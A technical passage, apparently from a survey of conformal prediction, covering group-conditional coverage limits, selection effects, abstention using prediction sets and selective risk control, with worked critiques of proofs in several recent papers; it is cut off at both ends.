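The same argument applies to every option, so each must be in the set at least 90% of the time at almost every input. A method could satisfy this by listing every option 90% of the time and none the rest of the time, regardless of the question. For numerical predictions, the intervals must have infinite expected length, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar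 impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at each input.

The argument depends on allowing every distribution, including ones where the right answer changes abruptly in a tiny region. If we assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes, coverage at each input can approach the target as the amount of data grows, but this gives no distribution-free guarantee at a given sample size. The argument also doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly. For example, if a form has only 20 possible combinations of answers, each combination can be a category.

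Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could achieve the weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. Sets with 99.5% coverage over the whole population achieve this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, its error rate is at most 5%. But these sets are usually much larger than 95% sets, and they need at least 199 calibration examples to exclude anything. Barber and colleagues proved that when no single input value has positive probability, essentially no method with this guarantee can produce intervals with a shorter expected length than those from this approach or a randomised version of it.

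The promise is so demanding because it covers even groups that nobody could identify in advance. Nobody can tell from a finite sample whether the outcomes contain random noise or follow a fixed but extremely irregular rule that determines the outcome at every input. If there is such a rule, then after calibration each input's set either always contains its outcome or never does. With 95% coverage overall, the missed inputs make up 5% of the population. Combining them with another 5% of the population gives a group that makes up 10% of the population and has an error rate of 50%.

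Useful guarantees therefore require a limited list of groups, such as age bands or sets of patients similar to a given patient. Barber and colleagues measure how rich such a list is by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For groups defined as balls around a point, this is one more than the number of features. With n labelled examples and at least 2n + 1 features, a method that must work for all exchangeable data can do no better with balls than if it had to cover every large group. When the VC dimension is small relative to the number of examples in the smallest group, the intervals can be much shorter.

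### Overlapping groups

A Mondrian taxonomy puts each example in one category, but the groups people care about often overlap. For example, a question can be both medical and written in Arabic. One solution is to make a category for each combination of attributes. This guarantees coverage in the original groups too, because each group consists of whole categories. However, ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, and many would have too few examples.

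Barber and colleagues instead compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group, with a small correction, and give each input the highest threshold among its groups. This works however the groups overlap, but it can make the sets much larger than necessary and can be hard to compute when there are many groups.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, let the groups share a threshold formula. They start from a restatement of coverage at every input. It is equivalent to requiring

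E[f(X) × (1{set contains the truth} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f of the input, where 1{...} is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If f is always 1, the equation says that average coverage is 1 − α. If f is 1 for medical questions and 0 for others, it says that coverage on medical questions is 1 − α. Requiring the equation for all functions is impossible in practice, so they require it for a chosen class, such as all weighted sums of a list of group indicators.

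The threshold for an input is then a sum of terms, one for each group it belongs to. For example, every question might start at 0.60, with 0.15 added for medical questions and 0.10 for Arabic ones. A medical question in Arabic would have a threshold of 0.85.

*Quantile regression* fits these terms by penalising each score above its threshold by 1 − α times the distance, and each score below it by α times the distance. Raising the medical term slightly lowers the penalty for every medical example above its threshold and increases it for every one below. With α = 0.10, these effects balance when nine medical examples are below their thresholds for each one above, so 90% are covered. The same condition holds simultaneously for every other group on the list.

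Fitting this formula only to the calibration data would ignore the new example. Gibbs and colleagues therefore include the new input in the regression with a candidate score, much as full conformal prediction does. For independent draws and a list 𝒢 of groups, their sets satisfy

1 − α ≤ P(set contains the truth | input is in group G) ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n + 1) P(input is in G)),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups. A randomised version has coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group. Without randomisation, the upper limit shows how much coverage may exceed the target. With 20 groups, 10,000 calibration examples and a group that makes up 10% of inputs, the excess is at most two percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the limit is 20 points, which allows coverage of 100% at a target of 90%.

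The guarantee covers only the listed groups. If medical questions and Arabic questions are both listed, coverage could still be low on medical questions in Arabic unless that combination is listed too.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups that depend on the label as well as the input. The method is named after Wassily Kandinsky, who painted overlapping shapes. It also allows partial membership when one can only estimate the probability that a person belongs to a group. The main algorithm fits a single regression and reuses it for every new input, which is much faster than refitting the regression with each new input included.

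This faster method gives only an approximate guarantee. With high probability over independent calibration draws, coverage in each group is close to the target but can fall below it. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the average number of examples per group. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, an earlier method that also fitted the regression only once sometimes fell far short of the target, even with fairly large samples.

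### Choosing a category after seeing the calibration labels

All these guarantees assume that nobody used the calibration labels to choose the categories. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 calibration questions and a target of 90%. The analyst finds the 100 questions on which the right option had the highest nonconformity scores, lists their exact wording, and calls them "hard". Every other question counts as "easy", including all new questions, because they are never on the list.

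The easy category has 900 calibration examples, and its threshold is their 811th smallest score, which is also the 811th smallest of all 1,000 scores. By the rank argument, a new question's score is among the lowest 811 of 1,001 with probability 811/1,001, so set coverage is 81%. If the analyst had listed the worst 500 questions, coverage would be 45%. The category p-value looks normal in both cases, but the proof fails because the rule treats the new example differently from the calibration examples. The rule puts a calibration question with a high score in the hard category but leaves a new question with the same score in the easy category.

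Choosing among ordinary categories can cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose there are 20 equally difficult topics with 19 calibration examples each, and α = 0.05. Each topic's threshold is the highest of its 19 scores, and coverage averages 95%. The analyst then deploys the system only on the topic with the lowest threshold, because its prediction sets are smallest. Assuming independent draws, average coverage on that topic is only about 83%, because the lowest of 20 thresholds is usually low by chance. With two topics, 1,000 examples each and a 90% target, the same choice would lower average coverage by only about half a percentage point.

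One safe option is to choose the categories on separate data. Ding and colleagues form clusters on one part of the calibration set and compute thresholds on the other. This leaves fewer examples for the thresholds. Their default formula assigns about 93% of the calibration data to clustering if all 1,000 ImageNet classes have enough examples.

If the possible categories are known in advance, another option is a high-probability guarantee for all of them at once, which lets the analyst choose any topic after seeing the results. For 20 topics with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, each topic needs at least 117 examples, instead of 19, before the sets can exclude anything.

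The analyst can also validly recompute the categories with the new example included, as long as the rule ignores the order of the examples. "Hard" would then mean the highest 100 of all 1,001 scores, and the analyst would have to repeat the calculation for each candidate label. Coverage is at least 90% in both categories, but the prediction sets make little sense, because a label can get into the set by fitting the question worse. The method excludes a label whose score ranks between 812th and 901st, because that is high for the easy category, but includes one that ranks between 902nd and 991st, because that is not especially high for the hard category.

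## Using prediction sets to decide when to abstain

The simplest way to turn a conformal predictor into a selective predictor is to answer when the prediction set contains exactly one label and to abstain when it is empty or contains several. Even if the sets contain the right label 95% of the time, usually fewer than 95% of the single-label answers are right.

Suppose there are two possible labels and 1,000 inputs, and the classifier answers only when the prediction set contains one label. At 95% coverage, about 50 sets leave out the right label. A set with both labels always includes the right one, so if 600 sets contain both labels and 400 contain one, all the errors are among those 400, and about 12.5% of the answers are wrong.

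### The error rate among single-label sets

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give a general formula for two labels. We write ε for the error level of the sets, to keep α for the target error among accepted answers. With smoothed p-values, a set misses with probability exactly ε. An empty set always misses and a two-label set never does, so

ε = P(empty) + P(wrong | single) × P(single),

which rearranges to

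P(wrong | single) = (ε − P(empty)) / P(single).

In the example, this is 0.05/0.40 = 12.5%. Without smoothing, the probability of a miss is at most ε, so the formula gives an upper limit. The guarantee for the sets therefore bounds the joint error of the single-label rule, not its selective risk.

*Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues, 2023) reports average set sizes for ten two-label data sets, from which we can calculate the error rate of single-label answers. The nonconformity score is one minus the label's probability, so the two labels' scores sum to 1. If the threshold is at least 0.5, no set is empty, and if it is lower, no set contains both labels. The table shows this calculation for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, at ε = 0.05.

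| Data set | Labels per set | Single-label sets | Error among single-label sets | Error when answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1.728 | 27% | 18.4% | 33.8% |
| Diabetes | 1.548 | 45% | 11.1% | 24.1% |
| Credit approval | 1.277 | 72% | 6.9% | 13.1% |
| Breast cancer | 0.969 | 97% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

On the German credit data, abstaining nearly halves the error rate but leaves it far above 5%. Johansson and colleagues warn that the error rate of single-label answers is almost guaranteed to exceed ε. The breast cancer data are an exception, because the model's own error rate is below 5% and the refused inputs have empty prediction sets. By the formula, the error rate of single-label answers exceeds ε exactly when empty sets make up less than a fraction ε of the refusals.

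Their own estimate of the error rate is nε/m, where n is the number of test inputs and m is the number that get an answer. This estimate ignores empty sets, but it closely matched the actual error rates in their experiments because their score produces no empty sets as long as some sets contain both labels. Other scores can produce both empty sets and two-label sets at the same ε, and the estimate is then too high for single-label answers.

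### Estimating the error rate without labels

The formula uses only the numbers of empty and single-label sets, which we can count without knowing the right answers. If n new inputs produce e empty sets and s single-label sets, the estimated error rate among the single-label sets is (nε − e)/s. With 2,000 inputs, ε = 0.05, 20 empty sets and 900 single-label sets, it is (100 − 20)/900, or 8.9%. Chow's method also estimated errors from refusals, but it required the true class probabilities, while this one assumes only exchangeability. The estimate becomes noisy when ε is high, because there are many empty sets to subtract and few single-label sets to divide by.

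The same calculation works within categories of inputs. For example, a clinic testing for Alzheimer's disease could calibrate separately for men and women and count the sets in each group. The calculation does not work for categories of labels, because the clinic cannot tell how many of the patients with the disease got an empty set.

### More than two labels

With more than two labels, a set with several labels can also miss. The error level then has three parts:

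P(empty) + P(single and wrong) + P(several labels, none right) ≤ ε.

Dropping the last term from the left side gives

P(wrong | single) ≤ (ε − P(empty)) / P(single).

For a question with four options, suppose that ε = 0.05, 40% of sets have one label and none are empty. The bound is again 12.5%. But if sets with several labels miss the correct label on 2% of all inputs, single-label sets can miss it on at most another 3%, so at most 7.5% of the answers are wrong. Finding this tighter bound requires labelled examples, because the size of a set doesn't show whether it contains the correct label.

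*Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) extends this use of conformal prediction to more than two labels and estimates accuracy or recall at a given reject rate. Producing more single-label sets at the same ε also lowers the bound. With no empty sets and ε = 0.05, for example, raising their share from 40% to 50% lowers the bound from 12.5% to 10%. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) chooses sets to balance producing more single-label sets against keeping the average set small.

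### Reusing one calibration set

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues credit the formula for two labels to papers from 2016 and 2019, but argue that these papers misapplied it. The formula gives the long-run error rate in the online setting, whereas the earlier papers used split conformal prediction with one fixed calibration set. In that case, a deployed system's error rate can stay above the formula's value, and the difference becomes small only with a large calibration set. Two of the colleagues, Johansson and Löfström, are correcting their own work, since they co-wrote the 2016 paper.

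We can get a guarantee for a particular calibration set by constructing the prediction sets at a stricter level ε′, given by Vovk's formula based on Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the prediction sets then exclude the true label with probability at most ε. The error rate among single-label sets is therefore at most (ε − P(empty))/P(single), where both probabilities refer to the sets at level ε′. The paper has ε′ instead of ε in the numerator, which gives a smaller upper bound than its argument supports.

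For ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 calibration examples, ε′ is 0.011, and the threshold moves from the 951st smallest score to the 990th. Vovk's exact binomial calculation requires only the 962nd. With 500 examples, the correction exceeds 0.05, so the formula gives no usable threshold. A stricter threshold usually leaves fewer single-label sets. If their share falls from 40% to 34%, the bound rises from 12.5% to 14.7%.

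### Reject rates that the rule cannot reach

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues illustrate the formula with three experiments. One applied split conformal prediction to the Spambase emails, reshuffling the data 1,000 times and each time using 500 messages for training, 500 for calibration and 100 for testing. It could reach very low error rates, but only by abstaining on many messages. Another used California housing data in ten batches. The training set started at 200 examples and grew by 100 with each batch, while the calibration set stayed at 300.

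The remaining experiment used full conformal prediction on 1,055 chemicals, labelled by whether they biodegrade. The nonconformity score was the distance to the nearest example with the same label. In each of 100 reshuffles, the predictor started with 100 labelled chemicals and classified 200 others. No value of ε, the error rate the user will tolerate, gave single-label sets for more than about 40% of the 200, so the predictor had to refuse at least about 60%.

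This happens because an input gets a single-label set only when ε lies between its two p-values. If they are 0.50 and 0.40, the set contains both labels at ε = 0.30, one at 0.45 and none at 0.55. When most inputs have two similar p-values, and these differ from one input to the next, no single ε can lie between the two p-values of every input. Raising ε turns some two-label sets into single-label sets, but also some single-label sets into empty ones. A system can avoid this limit by choosing the label with the highest p-value even when the set is empty, but then the formula for single-label sets no longer applies.

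The paper treats an empty set as novelty rejection and a two-label set as ambiguity rejection. This makes sense for the distance score, since a chemical far from every known example can get an empty set. It does not work for a score of one minus the label's predicted probability. With a threshold of 0.30, an input with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 gets an empty set because it is ambiguous, while an unfamiliar input with a probability of 0.99 for one label gets a single-label set.

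### Prediction sets for accepted inputs only

A system can also use some other rule to decide which inputs to accept, and then give a prediction set for each accepted input. For example, it might refuse blurred X-rays and list the possible diagnoses for the rest. A threshold calibrated on all X-rays does not guarantee set coverage for the accepted ones.

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery data set where the error level was set at 1%, but more than 30% of the sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong. This is consistent with the marginal guarantee if such sets are rare. For example, if 3% of compounds get one, an error rate of 30% among them adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall error rate.

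If we fix the acceptance rule before calibration, "accepted" and "refused" are simply two Mondrian categories of inputs. We compute the threshold from the accepted calibration examples alone, and the Mondrian proof gives

P(set contains the true label | accepted) ≥ 1 − α,

assuming exchangeability. In the running example, suppose we had fixed a confidence threshold that accepts 600 of the 1,000 calibration questions. For α = 0.10, the threshold for the sets is the 541st smallest nonconformity score among those 600. The model's own answer is right on 558 of them, so sets containing only that answer would already cover 93%. Over all 1,000 questions its answer is right only 75% of the time, so sets with 90% coverage need more labels.

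The acceptance rule can use prediction sets. For example, we could use half of the calibration data to construct preliminary sets, accept the inputs whose preliminary set contains exactly one label, and calibrate the final sets on the accepted examples in the other half. The final sets would have the promised coverage among accepted inputs, but some would contain more than one label. A compound whose preliminary set was {active} might end up with {active, inactive}. If we then accepted only the compounds whose final set has one label, the guarantee would not cover this second selection.

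### When the acceptance rule depends on the data

The guarantee can fail if we tune the acceptance rule on the calibration labels. Someone who tries 20 rules and keeps the one with the smallest sets makes the same mistake as the analyst who deployed the topic with the lowest threshold.

Rules that depend on the test batch cause a different problem, even if they use no labels. Suppose a laboratory has ten new compounds and accepts the three with the highest predicted activity. The calibration compounds were not ranked in that batch, so it is unclear which of them count as accepted.

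Jin and Ren solve this by swapping examples. For an accepted input and a candidate label, their method works as follows:

1. Swap the new input, with the candidate label attached, with one calibration example.
2. Apply the acceptance rule again. If it accepts the calibration example in its new place, add that example to the *reference set*.
3. Undo the swap and repeat for every other calibration example.
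4. Compute the conformal p-value using only the reference set, and keep the label if the p-value is above α.

Suppose the four highest predictions in the laboratory's batch are 0.95, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.80. If a calibration compound replaced an accepted one, it would be in the top three if its prediction were above 0.80. The reference set therefore contains every calibration compound with a prediction above 0.80, including those below 0.88, the lowest accepted prediction.

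When the candidate label is the true one, the new input and the members of its reference set are equally likely to have been in the test position, even after we condition on acceptance. The rank argument then gives

P(set contains the true label | this input is accepted) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee is marginal, assumes exchangeability, and holds for any acceptance rule that ignores the order of the calibration examples. The rule may use calibration labels as long as we rerun it in full for each swap. If there is a single test input and the rule treats all examples alike, the method reduces to Mondrian conformal prediction.

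A very selective rule can leave the reference set too small to be useful. If the laboratory accepts only the best of 1,000 new compounds, on average about two of 1,000 calibration compounds will have predictions above that of the second-best new compound. That is below the minimum of nine for α = 0.10, so the prediction set would usually contain every label.

Jin and Ren tested the method on predicted lengths of stay in intensive care, with 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They accepted patients whose preliminary prediction interval was at most five days wide. Ordinary conformal intervals covered too few of these patients' actual stays, while the new method reached the target by widening the intervals. On HIV screening data, ordinary sets had too little coverage for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too much for those with the highest. The pattern reversed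 with a different nonconformity score, so it is hard to predict whether selection will raise or lower coverage.

One can instead limit the *false coverage rate*, which is the expected share of issued sets in a batch that miss the true label. The share counts as zero if the system issues no sets. Jin and Ren point out that this limit does not address selection when the batch has only one input, because any ordinary conformal predictor already meets it. Their guarantee for each accepted input does not always limit the false coverage rate, but it does if it also conditions on the number of accepted inputs.

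In *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024) calibrate the selection and the prediction sets together, so that a system issues only informative sets, such as small ones. In *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026) derive the selection policy that is best when the probabilities are known, then adjust it to keep the finite-sample guarantee.

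### Selective Conformal Risk Control

Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, combine a minimum acceptance rate with a limit on the loss among accepted inputs. They first posted the method in December 2025 and revised it in April 2026. It has two versions, and the one called SCRC-T works in two stages:

1. Set the confidence threshold so that at least a chosen share of the inputs pass, such as 60%, counting the calibration inputs and the new one.
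2. If the new input passes, apply conformal risk control to the m calibration examples that also pass.

The confidence threshold treats the new input like all the others, so the accepted examples remain exchangeable. SCRC-T therefore guarantees an acceptance probability of at least 60% and an expected loss of at most α given acceptance. Both guarantees are marginal, and the loss must be monotone. However, the system has to recompute the thresholds for every new input.

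The standard rule for conformal risk control lets the total loss on the m examples reach (m + 1)α − 1. The revised paper rounds (m + 1)α up before subtracting 1, which allows slightly too much loss. With 600 accepted examples and α = 0.10, its formula allows 60 misses instead of 59, and set coverage can fall to 89.9%. With ten accepted examples, it allows one miss instead of none, and coverage can fall to 81.8%.

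The other version, SCRC-I, computes both thresholds once and reuses them. It estimates a lower limit on the acceptance rate and an upper limit on the joint loss, which counts refused inputs as zero. A pair of thresholds passes if the upper limit is at most α times the lower limit. If the draws are independent, the expected loss among accepted inputs is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw.

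These margins can be large. Suppose we have 1,000 calibration examples, an observed acceptance rate of 60%, α = 0.10, δ = 0.05 and 100 candidate pairs of thresholds. The lower limit on the acceptance rate is 55.3%, so the joint loss must be at most 0.055. But the margin for the joint loss is 0.067, so no pair can pass, even if its prediction sets contain every label and so never miss. With 10,000 examples, a pair passes if the observed loss among accepted inputs is at most 6.2%.

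Xu and colleagues report that the two versions perform almost identically on CIFAR-10 images and on retinal scans. On CIFAR-10, with a 70% acceptance rate, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, SCRC-I had a loss of 0.096 among accepted images. At these settings, the revised rule would limit the observed calibration loss to about 0.077, even with only one pair of thresholds and all 10,000 calibration images. The reported results therefore probably come from the December version, which had a smaller margin, and the revised SCRC-I would probably need larger prediction sets.

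The paper also suggests trying several acceptance thresholds and keeping the one that gives the smallest prediction sets on average, but notes that its theorem for SCRC-T does not cover this search. Yu and Liu's guarantee allows both thresholds to be chosen from the calibration results if the candidate pairs were fixed in advance and the draws are independent. For each pair, an accepted example contributes its loss minus α, and a refused one contributes zero. The average contribution is at most zero exactly when the selective risk is at most α, so the risk can be checked without dividing one estimate by another.

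Their bound also uses the variance of these contributions, which is small when the system refuses most inputs. As the minimum acceptance rate π falls, the margin on the selective risk therefore grows in proportion to 1/√π, rather than to 1/π as it does with a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. At π = 0.04, these factors are 5 and 25. On COCO, a collection of labelled photographs, the range of acceptance rates that Yu and Liu could certify was 22 percentage points wider than with a Hoeffding bound. On ADE20K, another image collection, the Hoeffding bound did better.

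## Bounding the expected error of accepted predictions

High-probability guarantees need a margin for unlucky calibration sets, and the margin reduces the number of accepted answers. Conformal risk control needs almost no margin because it bounds only an expected loss. It works for the joint error but not for the selective risk, and several recent attempts to extend it to the selective risk have errors in their proofs.

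### Conformal risk control and the joint error

Give each example a loss of 1 if the system accepts it and answers wrongly, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can turn an accepted answer into a refusal but never the reverse, so the loss can fall but cannot rise. The joint error is the expected value of this monotone loss, and the rule of conformal risk control becomes

number of wrong accepted answers ≤ α(n + 1) − 1.

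With 1,000 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the system may accept at most 99 wrong answers to those questions. It therefore accepts every answer that scores higher than the 100th most confident wrong answer.

A new answer is both accepted and wrong exactly when it ranks among the 100 most confident wrong answers out of all 1,001 questions. If there are at least 100 wrong answers and no ties, the probability of this is 100/1,001, or 9.99%, by exchangeability. The bound is therefore almost exact, and it requires no failure probability δ.

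In the running example, this rule accepts the 790 or so answers found earlier, and about one in eight of them is wrong. The answers ranked 701 to 790 are wrong 41% of the time, and the rule accepts them because it counts the 210 refused questions as having no error.

Adding questions that the system will refuse anyway raises the error rate among accepted answers further. Suppose we add 1,000 calibration questions in a language the model cannot read, all with very low confidence scores, and expect the same mixture in use. The rule now allows 199 wrong answers among 2,000 questions. The system accepts about 930 of the original questions and none of the new ones, so the error rate among accepted answers rises from 12.6% to 21%, while the joint error stays below 10%.

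Bai and Jin bound the joint error with another method that also covers graded losses. For each new input, they use the calibration data to compute an *e-value*, a non-negative number e for which the expected value of L × e is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss. The system accepts the input if e ≥ 1/α. Since αe is then at least 1, the expected loss from accepted inputs is at most α times the expected value of L × e, and so at most α.

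### Why a stricter threshold can raise the selective risk

A stricter acceptance threshold can raise or lower the error rate among accepted answers. If a system accepts ten answers and one is wrong, its error rate is 10%. Rejecting the wrong answer lowers the rate to zero, but rejecting a correct one raises it to 1/9, or 11.1%.

The same problem appears if we avoid the fraction by using Yu and Liu's loss for each example: 1 − α for an accepted wrong answer, −α for an accepted correct one and 0 for a refusal. The expected loss must be at most zero. With α = 0.10, refusing a wrong answer lowers the loss from 0.9 to 0, but refusing a correct one raises it from −0.1 to 0. Conformal risk control therefore does not apply, because it requires the loss to be monotone on every example, not only on average.

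Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest replacing a non-monotone loss with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one. Here, an accepted correct answer would contribute 0 instead of −0.1, so correct answers could no longer offset wrong ones. The total loss could then never be negative, but the finite-sample correction requires it to be, so the resulting rule would be valid but would refuse every input.

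Using the ordinary rule anyway can fail because it searches for a threshold that looks good on the calibration data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an artificial example in which every threshold except the strictest has the same true risk, and the losses at different thresholds are independent. Suppose this risk is 20%, the strictest threshold has no loss, α is 10% and there are 50 calibration examples. Each of the other thresholds passes if it has at most four losses, which has probability 1.85%. With ten such thresholds, at least one passes 17% of the time, and the expected loss is 3.4%. With 100, at least one passes 85% of the time, and the expected loss is 17%, above α.

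### A useless confidence score

The thresholds of a real selective predictor are not independent, since looser ones accept everything that stricter ones do. But a simple example shows that no choice of threshold can solve the problem in general. Suppose the examples are independent draws and every answer is wrong with probability 0.2, whatever its confidence score. We want a rule that guarantees

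P(wrong | accepted) ≤ 0.10,

where the probability averages over the calibration set and the new input.

The rule accepts or rejects the new answer based on its input, its score and the calibration data. None of these carries any information about whether the answer is wrong, so any answer the rule accepts is wrong with probability 0.2. The rule therefore breaks the guarantee if it ever accepts an answer.

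A finite calibration set cannot show with certainty whether the score is informative or useless, so a rule cannot reliably accept answers in the first case and refuse everything in the second. Suppose a rule sometimes accepts answers from a good model. If the inputs are the same but the score is useless, every pattern of right and wrong calibration answers still has a positive probability. The calibration sets that led the rule to accept can therefore also occur with the useless score, and the rule will sometimes accept answers in that case too. A rule that satisfies the guarantee for every distribution must therefore refuse every input, however good the model is.

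Bai and Jin remark that the risk among accepted inputs can be difficult to control in a finite sample without a model of the data. For single answers, this argument shows that such control is impossible unless the rule never accepts anything. The difficulty arises because conditioning on acceptance excludes from the average every calibration set that leads the rule to refuse everything. Jin and Ren's guarantee for prediction sets also conditions on acceptance, but their method can add labels to the set, up to all of them, when the evidence is weak, whereas a system that gives single answers can only refuse.

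Other guarantees allow some acceptance with the useless score:

| Guarantee, with α = 0.10 | What a valid rule can do when every answer is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|
| Joint error at most α | Accept half of the inputs |
| Selective risk at most α, except with probability δ = 0.05 | Accept inputs after at most 5% of calibration draws |
| P(wrong \| accepted) at most α | Accept nothing |

In the first two rows, 20% of the accepted answers are still wrong. The joint error is within its target because half of the inputs contribute no error. The high-probability guarantee allows misleading calibration sets but limits how often they occur. For example, a threshold fixed in advance that accepts 29 calibration answers passes the Clopper-Pearson test only if all 29 are correct, which happens 0.15% of the time here. The false discovery rate also allows some acceptance, because it counts a batch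 with no accepted answers as zero.

### LEC's linear constraint

This example contradicts a theorem in *LEC* (ICML 2026). According to the theorem, exchangeability is enough for the method to guarantee P(wrong | accepted) ≤ α from a finite calibration set.

The method, whose name stands for "linear expectation constraints", uses the contributions described above. It adds them up over the accepted calibration answers and requires

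(wrong accepted answers) − α × (accepted answers) ≤ −1.

It then chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies this condition. With α = 0.10, a threshold passes with 10 accepted answers and no errors, 20 answers and one error, or 30 answers and two errors. In the running example, the method accepts about 719 answers, just under the 722 at which the observed error rate reaches 10%. Fixed-sequence testing over a fine grid certified about 645.

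The experiments tested eight language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 8,000 open questions from TriviaQA and 10,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. The data were randomly split into equal calibration and test halves 500 times. The average error rate among accepted answers was just below the target. For OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, for example, it was 4.97% at a target of 5%. The table compares the share of correct answers that the systems accepted.

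| Questions, target and model | *LEC* | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 5%, Qwen2.5-14B | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| TriviaQA, 10%, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.0% | 52.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, 5%, Qwen2.5-3B | 25.5% | 18.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, 10%, Vicuna-13B | 27.9% | 13.7% |

The Clopper-Pearson version in this comparison tests every calibration score at the full δ of 0.05, so a valid version would probably accept fewer answers.

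When the average is just below the target, many individual systems still exceed it. If the true error rates match those in the running example, a normal approximation suggests that *LEC* would choose a threshold with a true selective risk above 10% for nearly half of all calibration sets of 1,000 questions. A marginal guarantee would permit this, but *LEC* does not provide that guarantee either.

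### Where the proof fails

With the useless score and α = 0.10, the ten most confident calibration answers are all correct with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7%. Their contributions add up to −1, so *LEC* accepts new answers that score at least as high. It can also pass with larger sets, such as 20 answers with one error. For a large calibration set, it accepts something about 16% of the time. Each answer it accepts is wrong with probability 0.2, twice the theorem's bound.

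The mistake is in equation 17 of the proof, which equates the new example's expected contribution at the chosen threshold with the expected average over the n calibration examples and the new one. This would be true if the threshold depended on all n + 1 examples in the same way. But the method chooses the threshold using only the calibration examples, and picks one at which their error is low. The new example has no influence on that choice, so we should expect its error to be higher.

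We can check the equation with ten calibration examples. *LEC* accepts any predictions only if all ten calibration answers are correct. The threshold is then the lowest of their ten scores, and a new answer scores at least that high with probability 10/11.

- The probability of accepting the new answer is 0.107 × 10/11 = 0.098.
- Its expected contribution is 0.098 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.0098.
- The calibration contributions add up to −1 with probability 0.107 and to 0 otherwise, so their expected total is −0.107.
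- The expected average over all 11 examples is (−0.107 + 0.0098)/11 = −0.0089.

The equation therefore implies that 0.0098 equals −0.0089. The proof cites conformal risk control for this step, but conformal risk control needs a monotone loss here, and *LEC*'s loss is not monotone.

*SCOPE* (2026), which lets a language model abstain when judging which of two responses is better, has the same gap. In its proof, *SCOPE* notes that the threshold does not depend on the order of the n calibration examples, then treats the threshold as if it did not depend on the order of all n + 1. *LEC* repeats this step in its proof for a system that passes uncertain questions to a second model. In one experiment, this system accepted 33.9% of questions at a target of 5%, up from 20.3% with the first model alone. The system searches over pairs of thresholds, which gives it more opportunities to find a pair that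 does well by chance.

*LEC*'s experiments could not have revealed the problem, partly because they count a split with no accepted answers as having an error rate of zero, whereas the theorem leaves such splits out. With the useless score, about 84% of splits would count as zero and the rest would average 20%, so the overall average would be about 3%, well below the 10% target.

The experiments also used thousands of calibration questions and informative scores. Under those conditions, adding or removing one question barely changes the threshold, so the system does only slightly worse on the new example than on the calibration examples. The theorem fails most clearly when the system accepts few answers and a short run of correct ones can determine the threshold.

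### A bound based on stability

Angelopoulos, in the 2026 paper on non-monotone losses, measures how much a single example affects the result. The method chooses the loosest threshold at which the contributions add up to zero or less. We can bound its error as follows:

1. Take the n calibration examples and the new one. Set aside each of the n + 1 examples in turn, choose a threshold from the other n, and record the contribution of the example set aside. By exchangeability, the expected average of these contributions equals the expected contribution of the new example in actual use.
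2. Choose one more threshold from all n + 1 examples. At this threshold, the contributions add up to at most zero by construction.
3. An example's contribution differs between steps 1 and 2 only if the system accepts it at one threshold and refuses it at the other. For α up to 0.5, the difference is at most 1 − α.

If F is the expected number of examples for which the decision differs, then

P(accepted and wrong) − α × P(accepted) ≤ β, where β = (1 − α)F/(n + 1).

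Dividing by the acceptance probability gives

P(wrong | accepted) ≤ α + β/P(accepted).

Angelopoulos bounds F by 2E[K], where K is the largest number of ranks the threshold moves when we remove one example. However, Corollary 3 of the paper gives the selective risk bound as α + β, without dividing β by the acceptance probability.

The useless score shows that the corollary is false as stated. With 10,000 calibration examples, an error rate of 20% and α = 0.10, only thresholds near the top of the ranking can pass, and K averages at most about 25 places. β is then no more than 0.0045, so the corollary would limit the selective risk to 10.5%, but the true selective risk is 20%. The system accepts only about 0.15% of inputs, and dividing 0.0045 by this rate gives 3. The corrected limit is therefore above 100%, which is valid but uninformative because no risk can exceed 100%.

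Dividing β by the acceptance rate matters much less when a system answers most inputs. Angelopoulos tested the method on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, and estimated β at 0.006. Without any correction, accuracy among accepted images was just below 90%. A β of 0.006 allows one extra percentage point of error if a system accepts 60% of images, but 12 if it accepts 5%.

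In practice, β also has to be estimated because it depends on the unknown distribution. Angelopoulos estimates it with the bootstrap, drawing repeated samples from the calibration data, and leaves a proof that this estimate is reliable to future work. The result is therefore a useful approximation, not a distribution-free guarantee.

Aldirawi and colleagues give a limit that does not need such an estimate. They assume independent draws and a grid of m thresholds fixed in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds α by at most

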